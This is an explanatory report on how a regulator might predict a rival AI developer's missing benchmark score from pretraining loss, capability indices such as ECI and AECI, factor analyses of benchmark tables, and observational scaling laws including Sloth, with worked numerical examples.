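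The regulator could instead allow for typical progress after pretraining by adjusting for release date, as Ivanov does. At a fixed loss, the index of open-weight models rises by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. For o3, which came out 11 months after GPT-4o, this adjustment adds about 6 points and leaves an error of 15. An average yearly rate can't account for a sudden change of method, and Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it doesn't include the change from ordinary models to reasoning ones. Ivanov is also unsure whether the rate applies to closed models.

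### When the exchange rate moves

The regulator can forecast from loss only if m, the value of a unit of loss, stays fairly stable. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, gave reason to doubt this in METR's analysis of 24 November. They fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's series, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR put the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times, and that the capability index did not accelerate to match.

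A regulator who used the 2025 trend to convert loss into index points would have overestimated later progress. In 2025 the index rose by 14 points a year while loss fell by 0.022, which would suggest that 0.022 of loss was worth 14 points. At the new rate of decline in loss, the index would then rise by about 100 points a year. OpenAI's AECI actually rose by about 17 points a year, from 149 for o3 in April 2025 to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

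It is a mistake to attribute gains from reinforcement learning to loss. While r was rising and L was nearly flat, a regression that left out r would have made m far too large. Once pretraining began to improve quickly again, the inflated m produced absurd forecasts. The pooled compute regression has the same flaw, since it attributes gains from better recipes to compute.

The line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 avoids this problem and does surprisingly well on Astra, forecasting 178. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and Astra has presumably had a great deal. Most likely, the line overstates the gain from lower loss by about as much as the gain from reinforcement learning that it leaves out. If so, Kaplan's lower bound already doesn't quite hold, because Astra is just below it.

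The mismatch may have other causes. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is small. The text is also code, which Ord points out has become a bigger focus of training. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. Ivanov found much the same relation between loss and the index on code, web text and miscellaneous data, which weakens the objection about code, at least for open models.

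OpenAI's unreleased model is a small example of the regulator's problem. It has a published loss of 0.732, but Anthropic had no index value for it. At 3.6 points per 0.01 of loss, the drop from Astra's 0.761 adds 10 points, for an AECI of about 187. At the 1.9 points per 0.01 implied by the move from o3 to Astra, the AECI would be about 182. The estimates differ by about four months of frontier progress, and both assume that OpenAI gains as much from reinforcement learning on the new model as it did on Astra.

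### Comparing one company's loss with another's

So far, every loss-based forecast has used a single company's figures, except those Ivanov made by testing the models directly. Raw loss values can't be compared across companies. Anthropic's published curve runs from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for its latest internal model, while OpenAI's has never been below 0.73. Putting Astra's 0.761 into the line fitted to the Claude models gives an AECI of about −160. That result is obviously wrong, but the same mistake would be much harder to notice if the two scales happened to overlap.

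One cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 each. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56, so the second model looks far better even though it isn't. Dividing by the passage's length in bytes removes the difference, because that length doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If the passage is 6,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.17 per byte. Davidmanheim, who raised the tokenizer problem, notes that OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment would not be hard. It may be needed even within one company, because OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for this.

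The text is a bigger obstacle. Faisal reports Kaplan as saying that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase and Anthropic uses different data and units. The shapes can also mislead, because every text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove. This sets the floor E in the scaling law for loss, and nobody knows how high it is for either company's text. A fall of 0.01 close to the floor may reflect much more progress than the same fall far above it.

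The shared test set that Larsen and colleagues have in mind might look like Ivanov's data. Ivanov assembled nine datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the training data of every model in the sample ended. New text matters because a model can predict a passage from memory if it has already seen it. Breadth also matters, because losses on the three mixtures agreed closely, while losses on individual datasets sometimes did not.

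Ivanov could run the models directly because anyone can download their weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the test or let an inspector do it. The test would have to use the base model, since reinforcement learning changes the probabilities that the finished product assigns to words. Every older model in the comparison would also need to be run on the same text, because a regulator could not convert B's loss on that text without the older models' losses.

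The rival could also deliberately raise its loss, which would lower the forecast. 机器之心 lists several ways Kaplan thinks a developer could do this with little harm to the finished model: changing how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) declines at the end of training, adding secondary training objectives, or switching to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train the model to predict the next token. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by letting it rise. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues note that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

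Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives unless a developer deliberately sabotages it. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered their loss curves when no rule depended on them. If B's loss could help trigger a halt, B would have a motive to inflate it. To catch this, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear.

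## Can one number summarise a model's benchmark scores?

Pretraining loss does not capture what a developer adds through reinforcement learning. Ordinary benchmark scores do, because testers run the benchmarks on the finished model. If B has published scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the regulator can use them to predict the missing score. If those scores all measure the same ability, a single number for B is enough. If they measure several abilities, B's model could be average overall and still excel at the skill the regulator is worried about.

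### Finding the common pattern in a table of scores

Researchers begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardise every column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each benchmark then has a variance of 1, so the total variance across K benchmarks is K.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the one that varies most among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance divided by K is the share of the table's variation that it explains.

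With two benchmarks the arithmetic is easy. If mathematics and coding scores have a correlation of r, the components are their sum and their difference (each divided by √2), with variances of 1 + r and 1 − r. When r is 0.8, the sum accounts for 90% of the variance and the difference for 10%. The sum measures how good a model is overall, and the difference shows whether it leans towards mathematics or coding. For K benchmarks, the first component's share is at least

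(1 + (K − 1)r̄)/K,

where r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks. Ten benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.7 therefore always have a first component with at least 73% of the variance, whatever makes the scores rise together.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. In its simplest form, a model's standardised score on benchmark b is

z_b = λ_b × g + u_b.

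Here g is the model's general ability, the loading λ_b is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and u_b is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck and marking errors. Principal component analysis mixes the variance that benchmarks share with the variance specific to each one. Factor analysis separates the two and describes only the shared part, so the percentages from the two methods aren't comparable. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) applies both methods to 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning or effort setting) with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. The first principal component explains 79.4% of the total variance, while the largest of three factors accounts for 74.5% of the shared variance. With only one factor, the second figure would be 100% by definition.

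The analyst also has to decide how many components reflect more than chance, since even columns of random numbers correlate a little. A common check, called parallel analysis, is to generate many random tables of the same shape and keep a component only if its variance exceeds that of the matching component in 95% of them. In Zhu's data, the first component has a variance of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79, and the second has 0.91 against 1.57, so Zhu keeps one. With only 96 rows, though, a modest second ability could easily fall below the threshold.

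### How Epoch AI builds its index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but most are missing because researchers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills less than a fifth of the table. They fitted their logistic formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), to the existing scores without filling in the missing ones. Each model gets one capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, for a total of 255 unknowns.

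They leave out any model with three or fewer scores, because it would do little to link the benchmarks together. Every C and D starts at 0 and every α at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts them all at once to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps estimates based on little data from becoming extreme.

The links come from models that took more than one test. Suppose a model has a capability of 2, judging by its scores on older benchmarks, and gets 27% on a new benchmark whose slope is 2. A score of 27% is a logit of −1, so −1 = 2 × (2 − D), and the new benchmark's difficulty is 2.5. Any other model that scores 50% on it must have a capability of 2.5, even if it never took the older tests. (In the real fit, many such models pull on each estimate at the same time.)

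The data alone don't determine the scale. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every C and D. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the slope to 1 and the difficulty to 0 for WinoGrande, a test in which a model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence. One unit of capability is therefore one logit on WinoGrande. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

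A regulator who predicts B's missing score this way needs the decisive benchmark's D and α, which are hard to estimate for a new benchmark. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty, D, of the newest benchmarks, because few of the models in their data do well on them. Overestimating D would make the forecast for B too low.

They also say that no single number can capture a model's capabilities. They used one to find out whether the crudest approach would give sensible results, and it ranked models roughly as users would. Its errors on particular benchmarks tend to be similar for models from the same developer, which matters a good deal when predicting a rival developer's scores.

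### Three scales that look alike

The values in Ho and colleagues' paper are small, such as 2.65. The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same basic model on a scale that is easier to read. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that produces a range of plausible values for each model, then a linear conversion that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.7 to 0.8 apart in the paper's units, depending on the version of Sonnet, so one unit equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points. The conversion is only approximate because the two fits use different data.

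A regulator converting an ECI value back into a benchmark score also has to undo some preprocessing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that Epoch rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero and, where it knows of errors in a benchmark, the best achievable score counts as one. Epoch put the error rate at 43% for most of the first version of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, so a raw score of 40% on those questions enters the fit as about 70%.

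ECI values have error bars, which can be wide compared with the gaps between rivals. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. That is a range of almost seven points, or about half a year of progress at 14 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error bars because they define the scale. Epoch AI adds that values may shift when new results come in, even for models whose own scores haven't changed, and that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. Such a model would worry a regulator looking for one dangerous skill.

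Anthropic's version, AECI, is a third scale. Anthropic (2026) used it in the report that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April, and changed the wording a day later to avoid confusion with the public leaderboard. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes it as the same method with Anthropic's internal benchmarks added. Anthropic published the values only as a plot, so the post's author had to read them off it. According to an online reference page, *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, with only a sparse link between the two sets of data. Comparisons between Claude models and rivals on AECI depend on that link.

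ECI and AECI values look interchangeable, so a regulator who subtracted B's public value from A's internal one could mistake a difference between the scales, such as the two-point gap for o3, for two months of progress.

### How many abilities have researchers found?

Published estimates of the number of factors behind benchmark scores range from one to eight. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for several factors in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) expected four abilities besides a general one, by analogy with human intelligence tests. Across 591 models and 12 tests, they found a general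 factor that explained 65.6% of the variance and a single weaker factor that combined knowledge and reading.

Later work mostly finds one main factor behind models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest recent figure, with the first component explaining only about half the variance and a second component of borderline significance.

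| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Factors or components kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 weaker | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | 1, plus 1 borderline | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
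| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, choosing new axes so that each task depends mainly on one of them. Rotation makes factors easier to name, but it divides the general factor's variance among them. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above an unrotated first component would hold at least 58% of the variance. The three factors also correlate with one another, at up to 0.51. The factor model fitted poorly, as one would expect with so few AI models. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 0.95 is a usual standard. The rule for deciding how many factors to keep matters too. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that used a more lenient rule than parallel analysis and found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

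The choice of tests explains much of the rest. Ilić and Gignac took most of their tests from one large exam, MMLU, and their three knowledge tests correlate at 0.98 or more. They accept that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor. Epoch AI's collection includes video, spatial reasoning and computer use, where models differ more. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models before running the analysis, so its figure of one half depends partly on how accurate those estimates were.

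Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor consists of tests of next-token prediction, so it is close to the pretraining loss discussed earlier. Models tuned to follow instructions did worse on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and better on reasoning (0.44). Training after pretraining was therefore already separating language modelling from reasoning in these models, the latest of which date from early 2023. Recent tables look more one-dimensional partly because they no longer contain tests of next-token prediction.

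### Why a high share of variance can mislead

Suppose the index predicts the decisive score with a typical error of 0.6 logits. The share of variance it explains is

R² = S²/(S² + 0.6²),

where S is the spread (standard deviation) of the models' abilities, also in logits. For a collection that runs from small old models to the newest flagships, S might be 2, and R² is 4/4.36, or 0.92. Among frontier models alone, S might be 0.5, and R² is 0.25/0.61, or 0.41. The index is exactly as accurate in both cases. A model with a forecast of 73% has a real score between about 60% and 83% two times out of three.

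The index adds less when the comparison is limited to frontier models. Guessing the frontier average for every frontier model would give a typical error of √0.61, or 0.78 logits. Knowing each model's ability exactly would reduce that to 0.6, an improvement of less than a quarter. The regulator therefore can't use a study's R² of 0.92 for all models to judge how well the index separates A's flagship from B's.

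The real tables cover a wide range. Krakauer's models run from Llama 2 in 2023 to later reasoning models, and release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each benchmark. After Krakauer removes that trend, the first component's share falls from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's more recent data, the same adjustment lowers the largest factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with 96 configurations the uncertainty on that drop runs from about −5 to +33 points. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of open models is largely a proxy for model size.

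Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations between benchmarks, which have a median of 0.73. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024, so the second is more likely to rank models differently from other tests.

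Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor itself is weakening. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explains 92% of the variance. Among seven from the following six months, it explains 77%, a drop Krakauer attributes to developers specialising in different things. For four later models, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, the figure is 64%, but four models are too few to test for significance.

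The restricted range could produce some of this decline without any specialisation. The earlier period is twice as long, so its models probably differ more in overall strength. Average scores had risen from 59% to 80% by the later period, so models had less room to differ, and small quirks account for more of the remaining differences. No second component passes parallel analysis in any period that Krakauer could test. Even if the restricted range explains the decline, general ability still accounts for less of the difference between two recent flagships, so a regulator comparing them is no better off.

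### "Claudiness"

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is the best-known attempt to describe what general capability leaves out. The first component has positive weights on all its leading benchmarks, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it amounts to an ordinary average. The second sets some benchmarks against others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
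|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office tasks in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | judging simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

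A model gets a high value on this component if it is better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its overall level. The five highest models are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness". The component is only slightly larger than random data would produce. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have exaggerated it, if a Claude model's nearest neighbours are usually other Claude models.

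Still, newer data collected in a different way show part of the same pattern. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, scaled to match the general one. A model with a general value of 155 might do as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160, a lead of about four months. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models beat their general value on software engineering in most generations. Their mathematics values lagged, but those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of their general value. A regulator who lowered every Claude model's predicted mathematics score because older ones lagged would now be lowering it too far.

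If models differ in more than one way, the index could include more than one ability. A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's model gives each model four, which it combines as

score = γ + (1 − γ)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a is how much the benchmark draws on that ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and γ is the guessing floor. The fitted abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-ability version.

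Four abilities are also hard to estimate from the available data. Results exist for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for each test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that each new release in a product line tends to improve on the one before, and that human experts do at least as well as less expert people. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some older models differently on practical tasks. If B's new model has few published scores, its position on the four axes will depend heavily on the assumption that it improved on its predecessor.

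### One ability, or many that developers pay for separately?

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for why a single component accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and every developer works on them.

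Both worlds produce roughly the same table of scores, but they lead to different forecasts for a rival. In the deep world, the regulator can use B's index value to predict its score on a skill that B never trained for, and the link learned from A's models should hold for B's as well. In the contingent world, that link reflects what the developers in the sample chose to work on. If A's model crossed the trigger because A trained it in a closely related professional field, and B trained its model in something else, two models with the same index value could have very different scores on the dangerous-capability test. Customers rarely ask for the ability to make weapons, so it is less likely than coding to have improved in step across developers.

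Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view, though such training might carry over to other tasks. Claude's mathematics gap has closed, but that doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic may have started paying for mathematics training too.

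Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that no developer had trained for, follow general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues have come close to running this test by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average result on these tests has a correlation of 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks, which favours the deep explanation. But the picture version of one of the tests, Raven's matrices (where the task is to complete a pattern of shapes), has a correlation of only 0.09 with the same average. Ten models is a very small sample, and trouble reading the pictures may explain this result better than poor reasoning does. Even so, general scores would have been almost useless to a regulator trying to predict that particular result.

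To test how much a single number loses, Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of economically useful work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explains 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors, re-estimated each time without the hidden benchmark, explain 81%. This gain is small but statistically clear with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, which fit these benchmarks less well, the average predicts better than the three factors. Ruan and colleagues also keep several components in their observational scaling laws.

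One number therefore provides most of the predictive accuracy for a benchmark that resembles the others. Zhu's setup made prediction easier because the eleven predictors always included three other tests of economic work. Zhu notes that hiding all four economic-work benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test. When the decisive benchmark measures a dangerous skill, B's published scores may include nothing so closely related to it.

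## How does an observational scaling law work, and what does it need from the rival?

An observational scaling law predicts a missing score from several measures of a model's ability, while a capability index uses only one. Ruan and colleagues call their method observational because they build it only from the scores of existing models, without training new ones.

### Three equations

The first equation turns a model's ordinary scores into a short list of numbers, the capability vector S. For ordinary benchmark i,

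scoreᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S.

The three entries of S are the model's values on the first three principal components of the table of scores. γᵢ contains the benchmark's weight on each component, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The same weights also convert a model's ordinary scores into S, so anyone who has those scores can calculate S without knowing how the developer trained the model.

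The second equation describes how ability grows with compute inside family f:

S ≈ θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f.

θ_f is the family's rate of growth and ν_f is its starting point. Both have three entries, and both differ from one family to the next.

The third equation links S to the target, which is the test with the missing score:

logit(target score) ≈ β · S + α.

Neither β nor α depends on the family, so two models with the same capability vector get the same forecast, regardless of who built them or how much compute they used. Substituting the second equation into the third gives back the straight line of logit against log compute, with a slope and an intercept for each family. Ruan and colleagues split that line into a family-specific part and a part that all families share.

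Suppose the decisive test is GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and models write out their reasoning before answering. Ruan and colleagues publish the formula they fitted for this case, which predicts the GSM8K score as a weighted sum of seven other scores. The table applies it to Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B and to BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, neither of which was in the data used for the fit.

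| | What it tests | Weight | Qwen1.5-14B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 5.03 | 0.694 | 0.309 |
| ARC | school science | 2.04 | 0.566 | 0.504 |
| HellaSwag | finishing everyday descriptions | −0.10 | 0.811 | 0.764 |
| WinoGrande | completing ambiguous sentences | 0.96 | 0.735 | 0.721 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | 1.75 | 0.521 | 0.398 |
| XWinograd | ambiguous sentences in several languages | −2.39 | 0.778 | 0.736 |
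| HumanEval | writing short programs | 2.58 | 0.396 | 0.122 |
| Constant | | −4.77 | | |
| **Forecast logit** | | | 0.57 | −2.32 |
| **Forecast score** | | | 64% | 9% |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | | | 3.4 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The two models took almost the same amount of compute, and a regression on compute alone would have given them almost the same score.

Interpreting the weights one at a time is risky because ordinary scores rise and fall together, and a regression can use one to correct for another. For example, the negative weight on XWinograd doesn't mean that knowing more languages makes a model worse at maths.

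### Llama-2-equivalent compute

A logit of 0.57 is hard to picture, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into compute. They ask how much compute a chosen reference family would have needed to match the model, and they use Meta's Llama 2 as the reference. For the GSM8K example, the Llama 2 line is

logit = 2.04 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹) − 5.53.

Solving the equation for Qwen1.5-14B gives log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹) = (0.57 + 5.53)/2.04 ≈ 2.99, or about 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For BLOOM, the result is 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing these results by the compute each model actually used shows that Qwen1.5-14B was about 2.9 times as efficient as Llama 2 on this test, and BLOOM about a tenth as efficient. As a check, the same steps applied to Llama-2 70B give 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the true figure of 8.4 × 10²³.

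A model's equivalent compute depends on which benchmark is being predicted. CodeLlama 34B, a Llama 2 model with extra training on code, used 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP. By the published formulas, its equivalent compute is 3.9 × 10²³ Llama-2 FLOP on the maths problems but 1.5 × 10²⁴ on BIG-Bench Hard, where the formula weights programming heavily. Equivalent compute therefore expresses a forecast for one test, and a regulator shouldn't use it as a general rating of the model.

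### How the forecasts did

Ruan and colleagues gathered scores on eight ordinary benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, with 70 million to 180 billion parameters. The first principal component of the scores explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explain about 97%. The first is roughly an average of the scores, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. Within a family, the first component follows log compute closely (R² above 0.9), while the other two follow it more loosely.

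They then fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and forecast the other 30. Of those 30, Llama-3 70B used the most compute, 75 times the cut-off. This is a harder and more relevant test than leaving out models at random, because a regulator will usually care about a rival that is stronger than most of the models with complete scores.

Four of the targets were tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, because models seemed to go suddenly from guessing to competence at a certain size. The tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The arithmetic tasks were too easy to predict with the usual cut-off, since many of the weaker models already did them almost perfectly. Ruan and colleagues therefore reduced the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value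 and dropped GSM8K from the ordinary benchmarks. The law still forecast where scores would rise sharply, often from models that did only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from compute had far larger errors, as expected when the same compute produces such different abilities in different families.

The subtraction task also shows what the extra components are for. Its fitted formula is

logit = 5.98 × PC1 + 8.74 × PC2 + 39.55 × PC3 − 4.68,

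where PC1 to PC3 are the entries of S. PC3 explains less than a tenth of the variance in ordinary scores, and a single index would have discarded it, yet it has by far the largest weight. But a weight that large makes the forecast fragile. Written in terms of the ordinary scores, the same formula multiplies XWinograd by 34, so an error of three percentage points on that one test moves the forecast by a full logit, enough to turn 50% into 73%.

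Agent benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out tasks over many steps, are closer to what a regulator would worry about. Ruan and colleagues used two, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and switched to models tuned to follow instructions, including closed ones. They held out the top 10% of performers and fitted the law to the rest, which were no stronger than GPT-3.5. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on both benchmarks and Claude 2's on AgentBench. Programming ability had a large weight in the fitted law on both benchmarks. When they instead held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is the worse direction of error for a regulator.

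The preregistered forecasts are the best evidence that the shared part of the law carries over to new families. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and by 1 September had collected 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. They could not have adjusted the formulas to fit these models, which did not yet exist when they published. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. On GSM8K without written reasoning, they were slightly off but still better than forecasts from compute.

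The law also clearly failed on a task that involves transliterating text into the phonetic alphabet. Its forecasts missed the shape of the real trend, though they were still more accurate than forecasts based on compute. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their ordinary benchmarks covers the skill. The law could fail in the same way on a dangerous skill that has little in common with school science and programming.

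### What the rival has to supply

The law works across developers because β and α are the same for all of them. But β and α only describe the step from S to the target, so the regulator still needs the rival's S, which it can get in two ways.

The regulator can calculate it from the rival's ordinary scores or use the second equation, which requires the rival family's θ_f and ν_f. With three components, a new family has six unknowns. Each tested member with known compute supplies three equations, so two members are enough to solve for all six. With no tested member, the regulator would have to use another family's constants or an average, which would mean returning to the pooled regression on compute.

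Suppose the regulator knows only that B used about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The forecast for B's GSM8K score would be around 64% if its recipe resembled Alibaba's and around 9% if it resembled BigScience's. The regulator can't use β or α to choose between these forecasts.

An observational scaling law can estimate a model's missing benchmark score from its other scores, but it can't predict scores for a model that has none. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this. In a revision two months after the first release, they clarified that their predictions rest on ordinary benchmark scores and not on compute. The first limitation they list is that the law suits the analysis of finished models and doesn't carry over directly to pretraining.

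Ruan and colleagues' compute cut-off accidentally held out some whole families. Going by the compute figures they list, every member of Llama 3, CodeLlama, Yi and the first Qwen series was above the limit, so at least 11 of the 30 test models came from families missing from the fit. Meta and Alibaba, which built three of these four families, had other models in the fit. Ruan and colleagues don't report a separate error for the unseen families, and such an error would only measure how well the law works for a new family with a full set of ordinary scores.

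The rival's scores also have to be comparable with other models' scores. Ruan and colleagues took most open models' scores from public leaderboards that test them all the same way. They couldn't do this for GPT and Claude, partly because the leaderboard's method requires the probability a model assigns to each answer, which the companies don't release. Instead, they used the developers' own figures for every benchmark except HumanEval. As a result, two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart have identical entries on the other benchmarks. In a real case, the inputs to B's forecast might come largely from B. The law also assumes that benchmark questions haven't leaked into the training data. If they have, B's ordinary scores and the forecast will both be too high.

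The regulator also needs scores from other developers' models on the decisive test, though perhaps not from many of them. When Ruan and colleagues chose 12 of their 47 models to cover the range of abilities as well as possible, the GSM8K forecasts were about as good as with all 47. A random choice did much worse, even with 20 models. Some of the models also have to score above chance, because otherwise, as with forecasts from compute, there is no trend to fit. In a later test on a harder leaderboard, Ruan and colleagues left out two benchmarks because hardly any open models did well enough on them to show a trend.

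### Sloth

Maia Polo and colleagues designed Sloth for a model that doesn't have ordinary scores, perhaps because nobody has trained it yet. Like Ruan and colleagues, they assume that a few underlying skills drive all the benchmarks. The difference is in how the skills grow. In family f, skill k is

skill_k = a_fk + b_k1 × ln s + b_k2 × ln t + b_k3 × (ln s)(ln t),

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The b coefficients are the same for all families, and only the intercept a_fk changes. The last term allows the benefit of a bigger model to depend on how much text it has read. Scores on MMLU-Pro barely rise with size in the Pythia family, whose models all trained on a small dataset, but rise steeply in Qwen2, whose models trained on much more.

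This reduces what the forecaster has to learn about a new family. With three skills and 12 benchmarks, each family adds three unknown intercepts, whereas a separate compute regression for each benchmark, with its own intercept for every family, would add 12. One small model's scores on the 12 benchmarks are more than enough to estimate three intercepts. Cai and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark scaling law for ignoring systematic differences between families and correlations between benchmarks. Sloth accounts for both.

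Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 30 open families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5. For each family in turn, they kept only the smallest model in the data, or the two smallest in a second round, and forecast the scores of the larger ones. Sloth often beat the alternatives, including the pooled compute regression. To avoid leaks, they also removed a base family's instruction-tuned counterpart when they tested that family. They never held out a whole family, so every forecast relied on scores from at least one model in the family being tested.

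They also fitted a version with one intercept for all families, which a regulator could use for a family that wasn't in the data. On some benchmarks it came close to the full method. But the data still included the smallest model from each test family, so this isn't quite a test on unseen families. On AgentBench they had to drop the family intercepts because there were so few scores that the full version would overfit.

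A borrowed intercept probably causes less error on a test of recall than on a test of reasoning. Maia Polo and colleagues labelled their three skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. They found that size and training text changed knowledge much more than the other two, which they think depend more on the family. Reasoning rose mainly with the number of parameters, and instruction tuning could raise or lower it.

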